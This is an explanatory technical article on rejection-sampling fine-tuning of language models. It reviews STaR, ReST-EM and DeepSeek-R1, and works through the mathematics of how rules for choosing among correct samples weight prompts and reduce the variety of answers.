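# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: how the choice among a model's own correct answers shapes its training data

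## What is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and where did it come from?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on answers it wrote itself. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the model then learns to reproduce some or all of the rest through ordinary training. Developers use RFT mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a machine can check the answers. It requires little human labour because people supply the problems and an answer key, while the model writes the worked solutions. The procedure took its present form in 2022 and 2023. By 2026 it had become a common stage in training reasoning models, usually near a reinforcement learning stage.

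A model often gets the same problem right more than once, so developers must choose which of the correct attempts to train on. Published pipelines use at least eight different methods, which papers sometimes describe in a single sentence of an appendix.

### The procedure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. It generates text by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is one way to adjust them.

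1. Gather prompts whose answers a program can check. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has 7,473 of them for training, each with a numerical answer. MATH, a set of competition problems, has 7,500. For programming, each task comes with test cases.
2. Draw N samples for each prompt. A sample is one complete response, with its written reasoning and its final answer. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the samples differ: the model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the probability of drawing that token is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates j. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the likeliest tokens. In the limit of zero the model always takes the likeliest one, which is greedy decoding, and a second sample would only repeat the first.
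3. Run the verifier on every sample. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the key, and for code it runs the tests. A plain answer check never looks at the reasoning in between.
4. Apply the selection rule. Some prompts now have no correct sample, and they drop out of the round. Others have several, and the rule decides which of these enter the training set: the first one that passed, one at random, the shortest, one for each distinct route to the answer, or simply all of them.
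5. Fine-tune on the selected samples. The loss is the one that developers also use for human-written solutions: add up −log π(token | prompt and preceding tokens) over the tokens of the sample, where π is the probability under the model. The tokens of the prompt do not count.
6. Stop, or let the fine-tuned model draw a fresh set of samples and go round again. One pass of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is a round. From the second round on, the developer can continue from the latest weights or go back to the original model each time and use the improved one only as a source of data.

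If a model solves a problem one time in four, its success rate p on that problem is 0.25. Eight independent samples then contain two correct ones on average, and the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. This probability is called pass@8. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single problem. Benchmarks report the average over many problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When the model generates N samples per training prompt, the average pass@N over those prompts is also the expected prompt coverage, the share of prompts that still have at least one correct sample after filtering.

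On-policy data are samples from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model treated as a rule for choosing what to do next). Solutions from a textbook or a stronger model are off-policy. RFT data are only loosely on-policy, because the samples stay fixed while the weights change, so they become slightly out of date during fine-tuning. If a developer returns to the original weights for round two, the original model is also trained on text from the improved model that round one produced.

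### What the name covers

The name comes from computational statistics, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A statistician who can't sample directly from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and tests each sample to decide whether to keep it. In RFT, the simpler distribution is everything the model writes, the test is the verifier, and the complicated distribution is what the model writes when it gets the answer right.

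The analogy is exact as long as the developer keeps the correct samples without further preference. Let r(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it is not. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

q(y | x) = r(x, y) · π(y | x) / p(x),

with π taken at the sampling temperature. Every wrong response falls to zero and every correct one rises by the same factor, 1/p. For a problem with p = 0.25 the factor is four. For a problem with p = 0.95 it is about 1.05, and there is little left to learn. For a problem that the model never solves the formula has no value, because there is no target to move towards. So the filter teaches the model nothing that it could not already write. It shifts probability among things that the model was already capable of writing, and a rule that prefers some correct responses to others (the shortest, say) shifts it further, to a distribution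 that plain rejection sampling would not give.

People also use the name for three related procedures. The oldest replaces the verifier with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score responses. In Lambert's account, the reward model ranks all N completions and the developer fine-tunes on the top ones. He calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field, and he shows how much the choice of "top" matters with an example of five prompts, each with four scored completions. Taking the best completion per prompt gives five training examples. Taking the five best overall gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best completion scored only 0.6. A ranking always puts some completion first, even when all of them are bad, whereas the verifier in RFT can reject every completion for a prompt.

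Best-of-N sampling is the same generate-and-score routine without the training. The user gets the winning response and the weights stay as they were.

The other two uses differ in where the samples come from and how many there are. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes "rejection fine-tuning" in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes M responses to each question, and every correct one joins the original data. This is filtered distillation, so all the data are off-policy. The rejection-sampling baseline in *LightReasoner* (2025) draws a single response to each GSM8K problem from the base model and keeps it if the answer is right, which leaves between 4,000 and 7,000 problems depending on the model. With N = 1, every rule for choosing among correct answers gives the same result.

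### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a model to reason in writing before it answers. The options at the time were to pay people to write rationales (explanations that lead up to an answer), or to put a few worked examples in the prompt and accept lower accuracy. STaR starts from about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that have answers but no rationales.

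In each round, the program places the worked examples before every question. The current model writes one rationale and one answer per question by greedy decoding, and the program keeps the rationale if the answer matches the key. On its own, this loop stalls because the model gets no training signal from the questions it fails, and the training set stops growing once the model stops solving new questions.

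The remedy is rationalization, which gives the model a second attempt at each failed question with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct among five options, and the model has to write a rationale that leads to it. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it enters the training set with the hint deleted. In probabilistic terms, the first attempt samples rationales given the question, and the second samples them given the question and the answer. Good rationales for hard questions may be far more common in the second distribution, but the model then trains on text that it might hardly ever have produced from the question alone.

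Each round fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on both kinds of rationale. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from that model each time because they expected that training one model repeatedly would lead to overfitting. The newly tuned model then generates the rationales for the next round, and the loop runs until performance levels off.

They tested it on GPT-J, an openly available 6-billion-parameter model, using three tasks. The first was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with a scratchpad for the carries. With worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without a scratchpad reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, accuracy improved in stages, because the model had to get good at sums of one length before it could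 solve enough of the next length to learn from.

CommonsenseQA is a five-way multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. The paper compares the 72.5% with 73.0% for GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. This comparison slightly favors STaR, because GPT-3 had been trained to answer directly and wrote no reasoning. Much of STaR's gain also came from leaving the worked examples in the prompts during fine-tuning, which raised the score without rationalization from 60.9% to 68.8%, about twice the gain that rationalization then added.

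On this test, blind guessing gets a fifth of the questions right and crude heuristics get about 30%, so a fair number of rationales pass the filter without sound reasoning.

On GSM8K, STaR reached 10.1% accuracy, or 10.7% with rationalization, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning. The version with rationalization found usable rationales for only 28.7% of the training problems, and hints accounted for just half a percentage point of that. This low coverage is a plausible reason accuracy stayed low, since the remaining problems contributed no training data.

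Zelikman and colleagues tried to raise coverage by drawing more samples at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7) in place of rationalization, but the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with reasoning alone. More of the correct answers came from bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the scratchpads drifted into nonsense. Generating ten samples also took about ten times as much compute as generating one. Nearly every later pipeline samples at 0.7 or above and does well, so the poor result probably had more to do with GPT-J than with sampling in general. GPT-J scored only 3.1% on GSM8K with worked examples, and a model that weak often reaches the right answer by luck. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on arithmetic.

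### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration, a method that Thomas Anthony and colleagues published in 2017, as their inspiration. In that method, a slower "expert" improves on the moves of an "apprentice" network, and the apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The expert is the same network with a tree search added, so the improved apprentice becomes the core of the next expert. RFT replaces the tree search with repeated sampling and an answer key, which makes a crude but strong expert. On the problem with p = 0.25, the model with eight tries and a key finds a right answer 90% of the time.

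Several groups worked on versions of the loop in 2023. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), by Hanze Dong and colleagues, works through small batches of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring sample for each prompt. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which Lambert lists among the prominent users of rejection sampling, were trained in a similar way, with a learned reward model scoring the samples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning and its abbreviation in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew up to 100 samples per GSM8K problem from a model already trained on the human solutions, selected those with correct arithmetic and a correct final answer, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original pre-trained model on these samples and the human solutions, and found that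 accuracy followed the number of distinct solutions more closely than the total number of samples.

The fullest early study of the loop over several rounds is by Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*. They call their version ReST-EM, and they derive it from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the picture is hidden. Let O be a variable that equals 1 when a response is correct. The aim is to maximize log P(O = 1 | x), the log of the chance that the model gets prompt x right. For any distribution q over responses,

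log P(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log P(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ π),

where the KL divergence measures how far q lies from the model π. The first step picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, and with a right-or-wrong reward this is exactly the distribution of accepted samples given above. The second step holds q still and moves π towards it, which is fine-tuning on those samples. Neither step can lower the bound. That guarantee belongs to the idealized algorithm, with unlimited samples and a perfect optimizer, and it concerns the training problems only.

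RFT is also closely related to reinforcement learning. For the same 0/1 reward, the policy gradient (the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the weights) is the average of r(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y | x), so wrong samples contribute nothing to it either. Standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing samples from the latest version of the model, whereas ReST-EM draws one large batch from a frozen version and then trains on it, which is much simpler to run for a large model.

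In the derivation, the exact q sums to one for every prompt, so every prompt the model can solve gets equal weight. In practice, ReST-EM optimizes the plain average of r(x, y) log π(y | x) over all samples, without that normalization, so a prompt's weight is proportional to its number of correct samples. Singh and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, a set of programming tasks, at temperature 0.7, and easy problems filled the dataset. They therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem. This cap reduces the weight of a MATH problem solved in 30 of 32 samples from thirty times that of a problem solved once to ten times.

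They ran the method on Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4. The tuned large model also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tried, and the gap was typically widest at k = 1. Accuracy improved most on problems that the base model had solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

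Further rounds helped less, and sometimes hurt. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with each round, but accuracy on the test problems did not. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, which has 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered the test score, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small problem set. They also tested whether one large round could replace several smaller ones. A single round with three times as many samples per problem scored 40.3% on MATH, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, which they take as support for iterating. The margins are thin, though, and the runs may be noisy, since training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. Repeating the runs to measure the variance was too expensive.

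Two other comparisons in the ReST-EM paper remain useful. The first is between restarting from the base model in every round, as ReST-EM and STaR do, and continuing from the latest weights, as ReST-EM's predecessor ReST does. The two methods did about equally well on APPS, but restarting was substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training set. The second comparison tested whether model-written solutions are better training data than human ones for reasons other than their number. It used about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, either the human solution or a randomly chosen correct one from the model. Training on the model's solutions gave better results. The paper's hypothesis is that these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway.

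ReST-EM draws more samples instead of using rationalization. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

### After reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1 and the pipelines of 2026

RFT began as a standalone training method and later became a step between other training stages. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one example. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained expert models with reinforcement learning, then used rejection sampling on their output to build the fine-tuning data for the final model. The aim was to keep the experts' accuracy but make the answers more concise.

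The better-known example came a month later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and proper format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a small set of readable examples, reinforcement learning, rejection sampling with fine-tuning, and a second run of reinforcement learning for general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

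In the third stage, the engineers sampled several responses per prompt from the model produced by the first run and kept only the correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge it against the reference answer. They also removed responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning, so they selected for style as well as correctness. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, mostly mathematics (some 395,000) and code (some 211,000). Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The engineers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the original pre-trained model, on all of these samples. In describing this stage, they gave no number of samples per prompt and no limit on how many correct ones they kept, so the process as described is the most influential example of keep-all selection.

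RFT serves a different purpose here than in STaR. The model has already learned the new behaviour through reinforcement learning, and the rejection-sampling stage trains a fresh set of weights to reproduce a cleaned-up version of it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirrored the recipe.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (Tencent, July 2026) closely follows this approach to train a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. After a first run of reinforcement learning, the team drew four responses per query and kept those that passed the reward check and whose reasoning a language model judged coherent and grounded in the image. They gave preference to queries whose surviving responses agreed with one another. That left about a million examples, which the team used to train the pre-trained checkpoint,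 along with direct answers to the remaining queries. They didn't continue from the reinforcement-learning model because, they said, its output had become narrow and further fine-tuning would have carried the narrowness over. They judged one round to be enough.

In other pipelines RFT comes first, as a warm-up. Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Zephyrus-R1*, trained Qwen models of 4 and 27 billion parameters to answer questions about weather data by writing and running code. They drew eight attempts per question at temperature 0.8, and an attempt qualified if it earned full credit and had used the required tool. The small model managed this in 31.7% of its attempts and the large one in 55.0%. At most two attempts per question went into the training set. The preference order ran from fewer code errors to fewer turns to shorter responses, and if two attempts still tied, the one with the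 lower sample number won. (For the large model, attempts that finished before the forced last turn also had an advantage.)

On 125 held-out questions, fine-tuning on these attempts raised the small model's score from 0.394 to 0.498. Reinforcement learning without this warm-up raised it to 0.572, but reinforcement learning after the warm-up reached only 0.521. The large model, which started at 0.648, did best with both (0.708), followed by reinforcement learning alone (0.687) and RFT alone (0.675). Yu and colleagues trained each configuration once and picked the best checkpoints on the same 125 questions, so the large model's two-point gain from adding the warm-up could easily be noise. The small model's five-point loss is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a warm-up on filtered samples can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

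### Selection rules in use

When developers explain their rules, they mostly cite balance between prompts. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught models to combine simple skills, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying, and used RFT to improve the combination. They drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 0.9 and picked one correct sample at random, so that the few prompts on which the model already did well would not fill the dataset. Yu and colleagues give almost the same reason for their limit of two, and neither group tested its rule against another.

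Other rules select answers by their content. Yuan and colleagues keep distinct solutions to add variety, while the preference order in Zephyrus-R1 favors tidy, economical work. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 keeps the shortest correct response, and the MusaCoder pipeline for code keeps four to eight correct responses.

| Selection rule | Pipeline | What enters the training set for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
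| One greedy sample | STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | The single greedy response if it is correct; otherwise a hinted one, if that is correct |
| One random correct sample | Composable chain-of-thought (Yin and colleagues) | One correct response out of ten drawn |
| Distinct solutions | The original RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | One response for each different list of equations, out of up to 100 drawn |
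| Capped number | ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | At most ten correct responses out of 32 (MATH) or 64 (APPS) |
| Fixed preference order | Zephyrus-R1 (Yu and colleagues) | At most two out of eight: fewest code errors, then fewest turns, then shortest |
| Shortest | Kimi k1.5 | The shortest correct response |
| Pool of several | MusaCoder | Four to eight correct responses |
| All correct samples | *DeepSeek-R1* | Every correct response that also passes the readability filters |

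## What kind of dataset does keeping the first correct answer produce?

First-correct selection keeps the first sample of a prompt that passes the verifier. A program can draw one sample at a time and stop at the first success, or it can draw all N and read through them in order. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads through them in order, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that re-sorts lists of recommended items. The frozen model wrote eight responses to each prompt. A program then went through them in the order of generation and kept at most one: the first that finished its reasoning, gave a valid new ordering and put the known right item on top. That left 1,940 examples and a prompt coverage of 32.33%. (First-correct truncation, which cuts one long response off after the point where it first reaches the right answer,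 is a different operation.)

If the draws are independent, the first correct answer has the same distribution as later correct ones, so it is no more likely to be obvious or typical of the model.

### The first correct sample is a random correct sample

Take one prompt with success rate p, and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y. For a particular correct response y to be the first success on draw i, the previous i − 1 draws must all fail and draw i must produce y. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(i−1) · π(y). Adding these up for i = 1 to N gives

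π(y) · (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

The probability of at least one correct sample in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Dividing the probability that y is the first correct sample by this gives π(y)/p, the distribution of that sample given that there is one. This is also the distribution of accepted samples from plain rejection sampling, and it does not depend on the sampling budget N.

Picking a correct sample at random produces the same distribution of training data as keeping the first. Once the verifier has marked which of the eight draws passed, each passing draw is an independent sample from π(y)/p, whatever its position, so keeping the last would make no difference either. The random pick that Yin and colleagues used and the first-in-order pick of the recommender pipeline are therefore equivalent in their effect on the data. Only a rule that depends on the content of the responses, such as their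 length or likelihood, can produce a different mix.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this target the success-conditioned policy and measures its distance from the original model with the χ² divergence. This is the average of (q/π − 1)² over the original model's responses, where q is the target and π is the original model. Treating a whole response as a single choice gives a divergence of (1 − p)/p, where p is the original model's success rate. This is also the relative gain in success rate from matching the target. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 2.3 when p is 0.3, and 49 when p is 0.02.

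### How each rule weights the prompts

The rules do differ in how much each prompt counts. Here a short calculation helps. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses, so its gradient ∇p (the direction in which the weights should move to raise p) is the sum of π(y) · ∇log π(y) over the same responses. Dividing by p turns that sum into an average over correct responses:

average of ∇log π(y) over correct y = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

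The left-hand side is the average gradient at the first step of fine-tuning on one correct sample. If the selection rule ignores the content of the answers, each kept sample therefore contributes ∇log p for its prompt on average, and all that remains is to determine how many samples each prompt supplies.

Under keep-all selection a prompt supplies Np samples on average, so its total contribution is Np · ∇log p = N∇p. Apart from the constant N, this is the gradient of p itself, the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. Under first-correct selection a prompt supplies one sample if it has any, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its contribution is

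((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p) · ∇p.

The factor in front is close to N for very hard prompts and close to 1 for very easy ones. It is the derivative of a simple expression,

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^N/N],

which consists of the first N terms of the series for log p. With N = 1 the developer is maximizing p, and as N grows the objective approaches log p.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived an objective of this form for a slightly different procedure, which averages the gradient over all the correct samples for a prompt and skips the prompt if there are none. They also showed that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has appeared, with no cap on the draws, optimizes log p exactly. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, also obtained the truncated series and showed that its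 gradient equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on up to pass@N. A larger sampling budget therefore changes the training objective as well as making the estimate less noisy. They call their method MaxRL.

Averaging over all correct samples gives the same expected gradient as keeping just one, but with less noise. A variance formula in *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) quantifies the difference. Part of the noise comes from whether the prompt had any correct samples, and this part is the same under both rules. The rest comes from which correct samples were drawn, and averaging over K of them divides it by K. With eight draws, averaging removes about 86% of this second part for a prompt with p = 0.9 and about half for p = 0.3. It removes only 4% for p = 0.02, because a prompt that hard almost never has a second correct sample to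 average.

A developer can get this average from a fixed dataset by keeping all K correct samples and weighting each by 1/K in the loss. This takes more training compute because the model has to process K samples instead of one. The formulas apply to a loss that sums over the tokens of each sample, as in the standard procedure. A loss that first averages over the tokens within each sample follows neither p nor log p.

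The table below compares the weights on ∇p. It includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying a row by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

| Method | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.02 |
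|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One per prompt, N = 8 | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 1.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Exact log p | 1/p | 1.1 | 3.3 | 50 |
| GRPO (idealized) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight on hard prompts is desirable. Tajwar and colleagues regard log p as the principled objective because ordinary supervised learning also maximizes the log-likelihood of the right answer. Davis and Recht point out that the analogy with maximum likelihood only really works when a question has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any rescaling of p to p itself. They compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better option varies by task. Zheng reaches a similar position by studying a family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives the objective p and γ = 1 gives log p. He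 finds that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how easily training can move each prompt's success rate, and the noise.

The experiments so far favor an objective close to log p. Tajwar and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, on GSM8K for up to 50 passes over the data. GRPO and RLOO, an algorithm that maximizes p, reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them at around 30 passes and finished with higher accuracy. They also trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. There, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons.

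The weight matters most when success is rare. On a maze task with a million training mazes, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with four. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extended MaxRL to tasks with partial credit by applying the same weight at every reward threshold. They report that a model trained this way learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximize average reward failed.

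These results come from reinforcement learning, though, and the models drew fresh samples at every step. The working version of MaxRL also lowers the probability of wrong samples to reduce noise. RFT does neither, so the experiments support the weighting in general but don't test it on a fixed set of correct answers.

### Three prompts with eight draws each

Suppose a dataset has three prompts, which the model solves 90%, 30% and 2% of the time, and the developer samples up to eight answers for each.

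| Success rate | Keep-all: examples (share) | First-correct: examples (share) | Draws if sampling stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 (74%) | 1.00 (48%) | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 (25%) | 0.94 (45%) | 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 (2%) | 0.15 (7%) | 7.5 |
| Total | 9.8 | 2.1 | 11.7 |

All the numbers are averages over many repetitions. With keep-all selection, three quarters of the training examples come from the easy prompt, which the model already solves nine times out of ten. First-correct selection gives the easy and medium prompts almost equal shares and raises the hard prompt's share from 2% to 7%. The hard prompt's share rises only because first-correct selection discards examples from the easier prompts. The hard prompt itself yields 0.16 examples under keep-all and 0.15 under first-correct, and 85% of the time it yields none.

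Stopping at the first success cuts the number of draws from 24 to about 11.7, and nearly two thirds of those go to the hard prompt. The expected number of draws for a prompt is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is also the weight on ∇p from the previous section. The two are equal because each draw contributes ∇p on average: failures contribute nothing, and successes, which occur with probability p, contribute an average of ∇p/p. A prompt's weight is therefore the expected number of times the model attempts it. Keep-all attempts every prompt eight times and so weights every ∇p equally, while stopping early gives harder prompts more weight because they take more attempts.

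Stopping at the first success saves samples but makes the estimate of p less precise. After eight draws with three successes, a developer can put the success rate at roughly 0.38, give or take 0.17. If the program stopped at the first success, the developer knows only which draw succeeded. A success on draw one would happen 90% of the time with the easy prompt and 30% of the time with the medium one, so it does little to tell them apart. A developer who wants to remove problems that are too easy, or to spend more samples on the hard ones in the next round, would miss the more precise estimate. The recommender pipeline drew all eight responses anyway, so it could still have counted the successes.

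### From the first step to a finished model

The equivalence between these rules and their objectives holds for the first training step, while the model is still the one that generated the samples. Russo proves that, for the pooled set of successful samples, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Later steps are ordinary supervised steps towards the fixed target q and no longer follow the gradient of the current model's success rate.

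Even the first step is only approximately right in most pipelines. Singh and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, so their data came from a sharper distribution than the one the loss trains. STaR and ReST-EM increase this mismatch in later rounds by restarting training from the original weights.

If the model could fit every prompt separately, a prompt's share of the dataset would stop mattering after many passes over the data. The best fit for a prompt is the distribution of its training answers, whether the prompt supplies 2% of the dataset or 74%. Davis and Recht make the same point about their objectives, all of which end with every prompt solved every time if the model is flexible enough and optimization is perfect. In a real run, training on different prompts changes the same parameters and stops early, so the weighting still affects which problems improve and how fast.

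The number of answers kept per prompt matters more as training continues. If a prompt has one kept answer, a perfect fit puts all the probability on that text, whereas with seven it spreads the probability over all seven. First-correct selection and averaging over all correct samples give the same first update on average, but with further training the first moves the model towards memorizing one answer, while the second leaves it with several.

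Stopping short of a perfect fit is not necessarily a problem. Russo shows that if the fine-tuned model's loss exceeds that of the exact target by Δ, its success rate differs from the target's by at most √(Δ/2). For example, an excess of 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) per response lowers the success rate by at most ten percentage points. But the bound assumes that Δ is measured on the true distribution of successes, and a model that has memorized one answer per prompt can have a very low loss on its training set and a much higher loss on the other correct answers the original model could have given.

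### Three ways to solve the same problem

Consider next a single prompt that has three correct strategies. The model uses A in 60% of its draws, B in 25% and C in 5%, and the remaining 10% of draws are wrong. C is the shortest solution and A the longest. With eight draws, the rules produce these shares:

| Selection rule | A | B | C | Examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct, or one at random | 67% | 28% | 6% | 1.0 |
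| Keep all | 67% | 28% | 6% | 7.2 |
| One of each strategy | 45% | 40% | 15% | 2.2 |
| Shortest | 6% | 61% | 34% | 1.0 |

The figures for first-correct selection are the original probabilities divided by 0.9, and they would be the same however many answers were drawn. Keep-all has the same expected mix but keeps about seven examples per prompt, so strategy C gets into the dataset 34% of the time instead of 6%.

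Keeping one answer per strategy flattens the distribution, because extra copies of A are discarded. A appears in almost every batch of eight samples, B in 90% and C in 34%. Dividing each figure by their sum gives the shares in the table. These shares depend on the number of samples. With 64 per batch, C would appear in 96% of batches and the three strategies would have nearly equal shares.

Keeping the shortest correct answer reverses the order. This rule keeps a C answer whenever one appears, a B answer when there is no C, and an A answer only if all the correct draws used A. With 64 draws it would keep C 96% of the time, although the model uses C for one answer in twenty. More draws therefore make the shortest-answer rule favor C more heavily, but they don't change the mix that the first-correct rule produces. If a developer has no reason to favor one kind of correct answer, this neutrality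 is the main advantage of the first-correct rule over rules that rank by content.

### Repeated rounds

With a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, repeating the procedure does nothing to the balance among correct answers. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give a formula for this. When each attempt is a single choice a with expected reward R(a), the probability of a after k rounds is proportional to

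π₀(a) · R(a)^k,

where π₀ is the starting model. Every correct answer has R = 1, and one to any power is one, so two correct answers keep their original odds forever. Every wrong answer has R = 0 and disappears in the first round. Brun and Sun also prove that repeated rounds converge to the best behavior available among the choices that the starting model makes with some probability.

The odds do change if rewards are unreliable. If two equally good programs pass a flaky test suite 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, each round multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5. After five rounds the odds have grown 7.6-fold, even though each round kept a fair sample of the programs that passed.

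Real rounds use only a handful of samples, so correct strategies can vanish by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this process for n-gram models, which predict each word by counting which words followed the preceding few in a body of text. If a form has frequency f and the next generation trains on M samples, the form is missing from all of them with probability (1 − f)^M. In the simplest version of the model, a form missing from one generation's samples never comes back. Its expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, however, so it disappears only by chance.

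In the example, strategy C makes up 5.6% of correct answers. If the developer keeps one correct answer per prompt, C is missing 94% of the time. With four answers, it is missing 80% of the time, with eight 63%, and with fifty 6%.

The loss of variety has a simple formula in an idealized case, where the fine-tuned model reproduces the K kept answers of each prompt exactly and in proportion. Let H be the probability that two independent correct answers to the prompt use different strategies. In the example H is 0.48. Now draw two answers from the fine-tuned model. With probability 1/K, both are copies of the same kept answer and cannot differ. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the previous model, and differ with probability H. The new value is therefore H · (1 − 1/K) on average, and after t rounds it is

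H · (1 − 1/K)^t.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies this formula from population genetics to models that learn from their own output. Gilestro does not filter the output for correctness, so applying the formula to correct answers here is an adaptation. With K = 4, the example's H falls from 0.48 to 0.36 after one round and to 0.11 after five. With K = 1, it falls to zero after the first round. Answers then vary only between prompts. Across a thousand similar prompts, the model would always use C on 6% and never use it on the rest.

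Real language models don't behave quite like this, because they share weights across prompts and learn ways of solving problems as well as particular texts. If a thousand training problems allow the same three strategies, first-correct selection yields around 56 examples of C. A model that learned the overall mix and applied it to every problem would lose almost nothing, because the relevant K would be closer to a thousand than to one. How much a model actually loses on a given dataset is somewhere in between, and depends on how similar the problems are and how long the model trains.

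Trained networks also make copying errors, which can slow or speed up the loss of variety. Gilestro found that small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow his equations. The formula is therefore best read as a warning about the direction of the risk when K is small, and diversity has to be measured separately.

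Examples from outside the loop can slow the loss of variety. In Gilestro's model, one fresh example per generation from the original source preserves about two thirds of the source's variety, and ten preserve about 95%, however many self-generated samples accompany them. Pipelines such as that of Yuan and colleagues also use outside examples, adding human solutions to the model's own. But the benefit in Gilestro's model depends on new examples arriving each generation. Adding the same human solution to a prompt in every round would preserve that solution without helping to preserve the others.

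### When the first answer is not a neutral choice

Everything so far assumes that the draws for a prompt are independent and come from one distribution. Common ways of speeding up sampling, or of getting a correct answer when sampling has failed to produce one, break this assumption.

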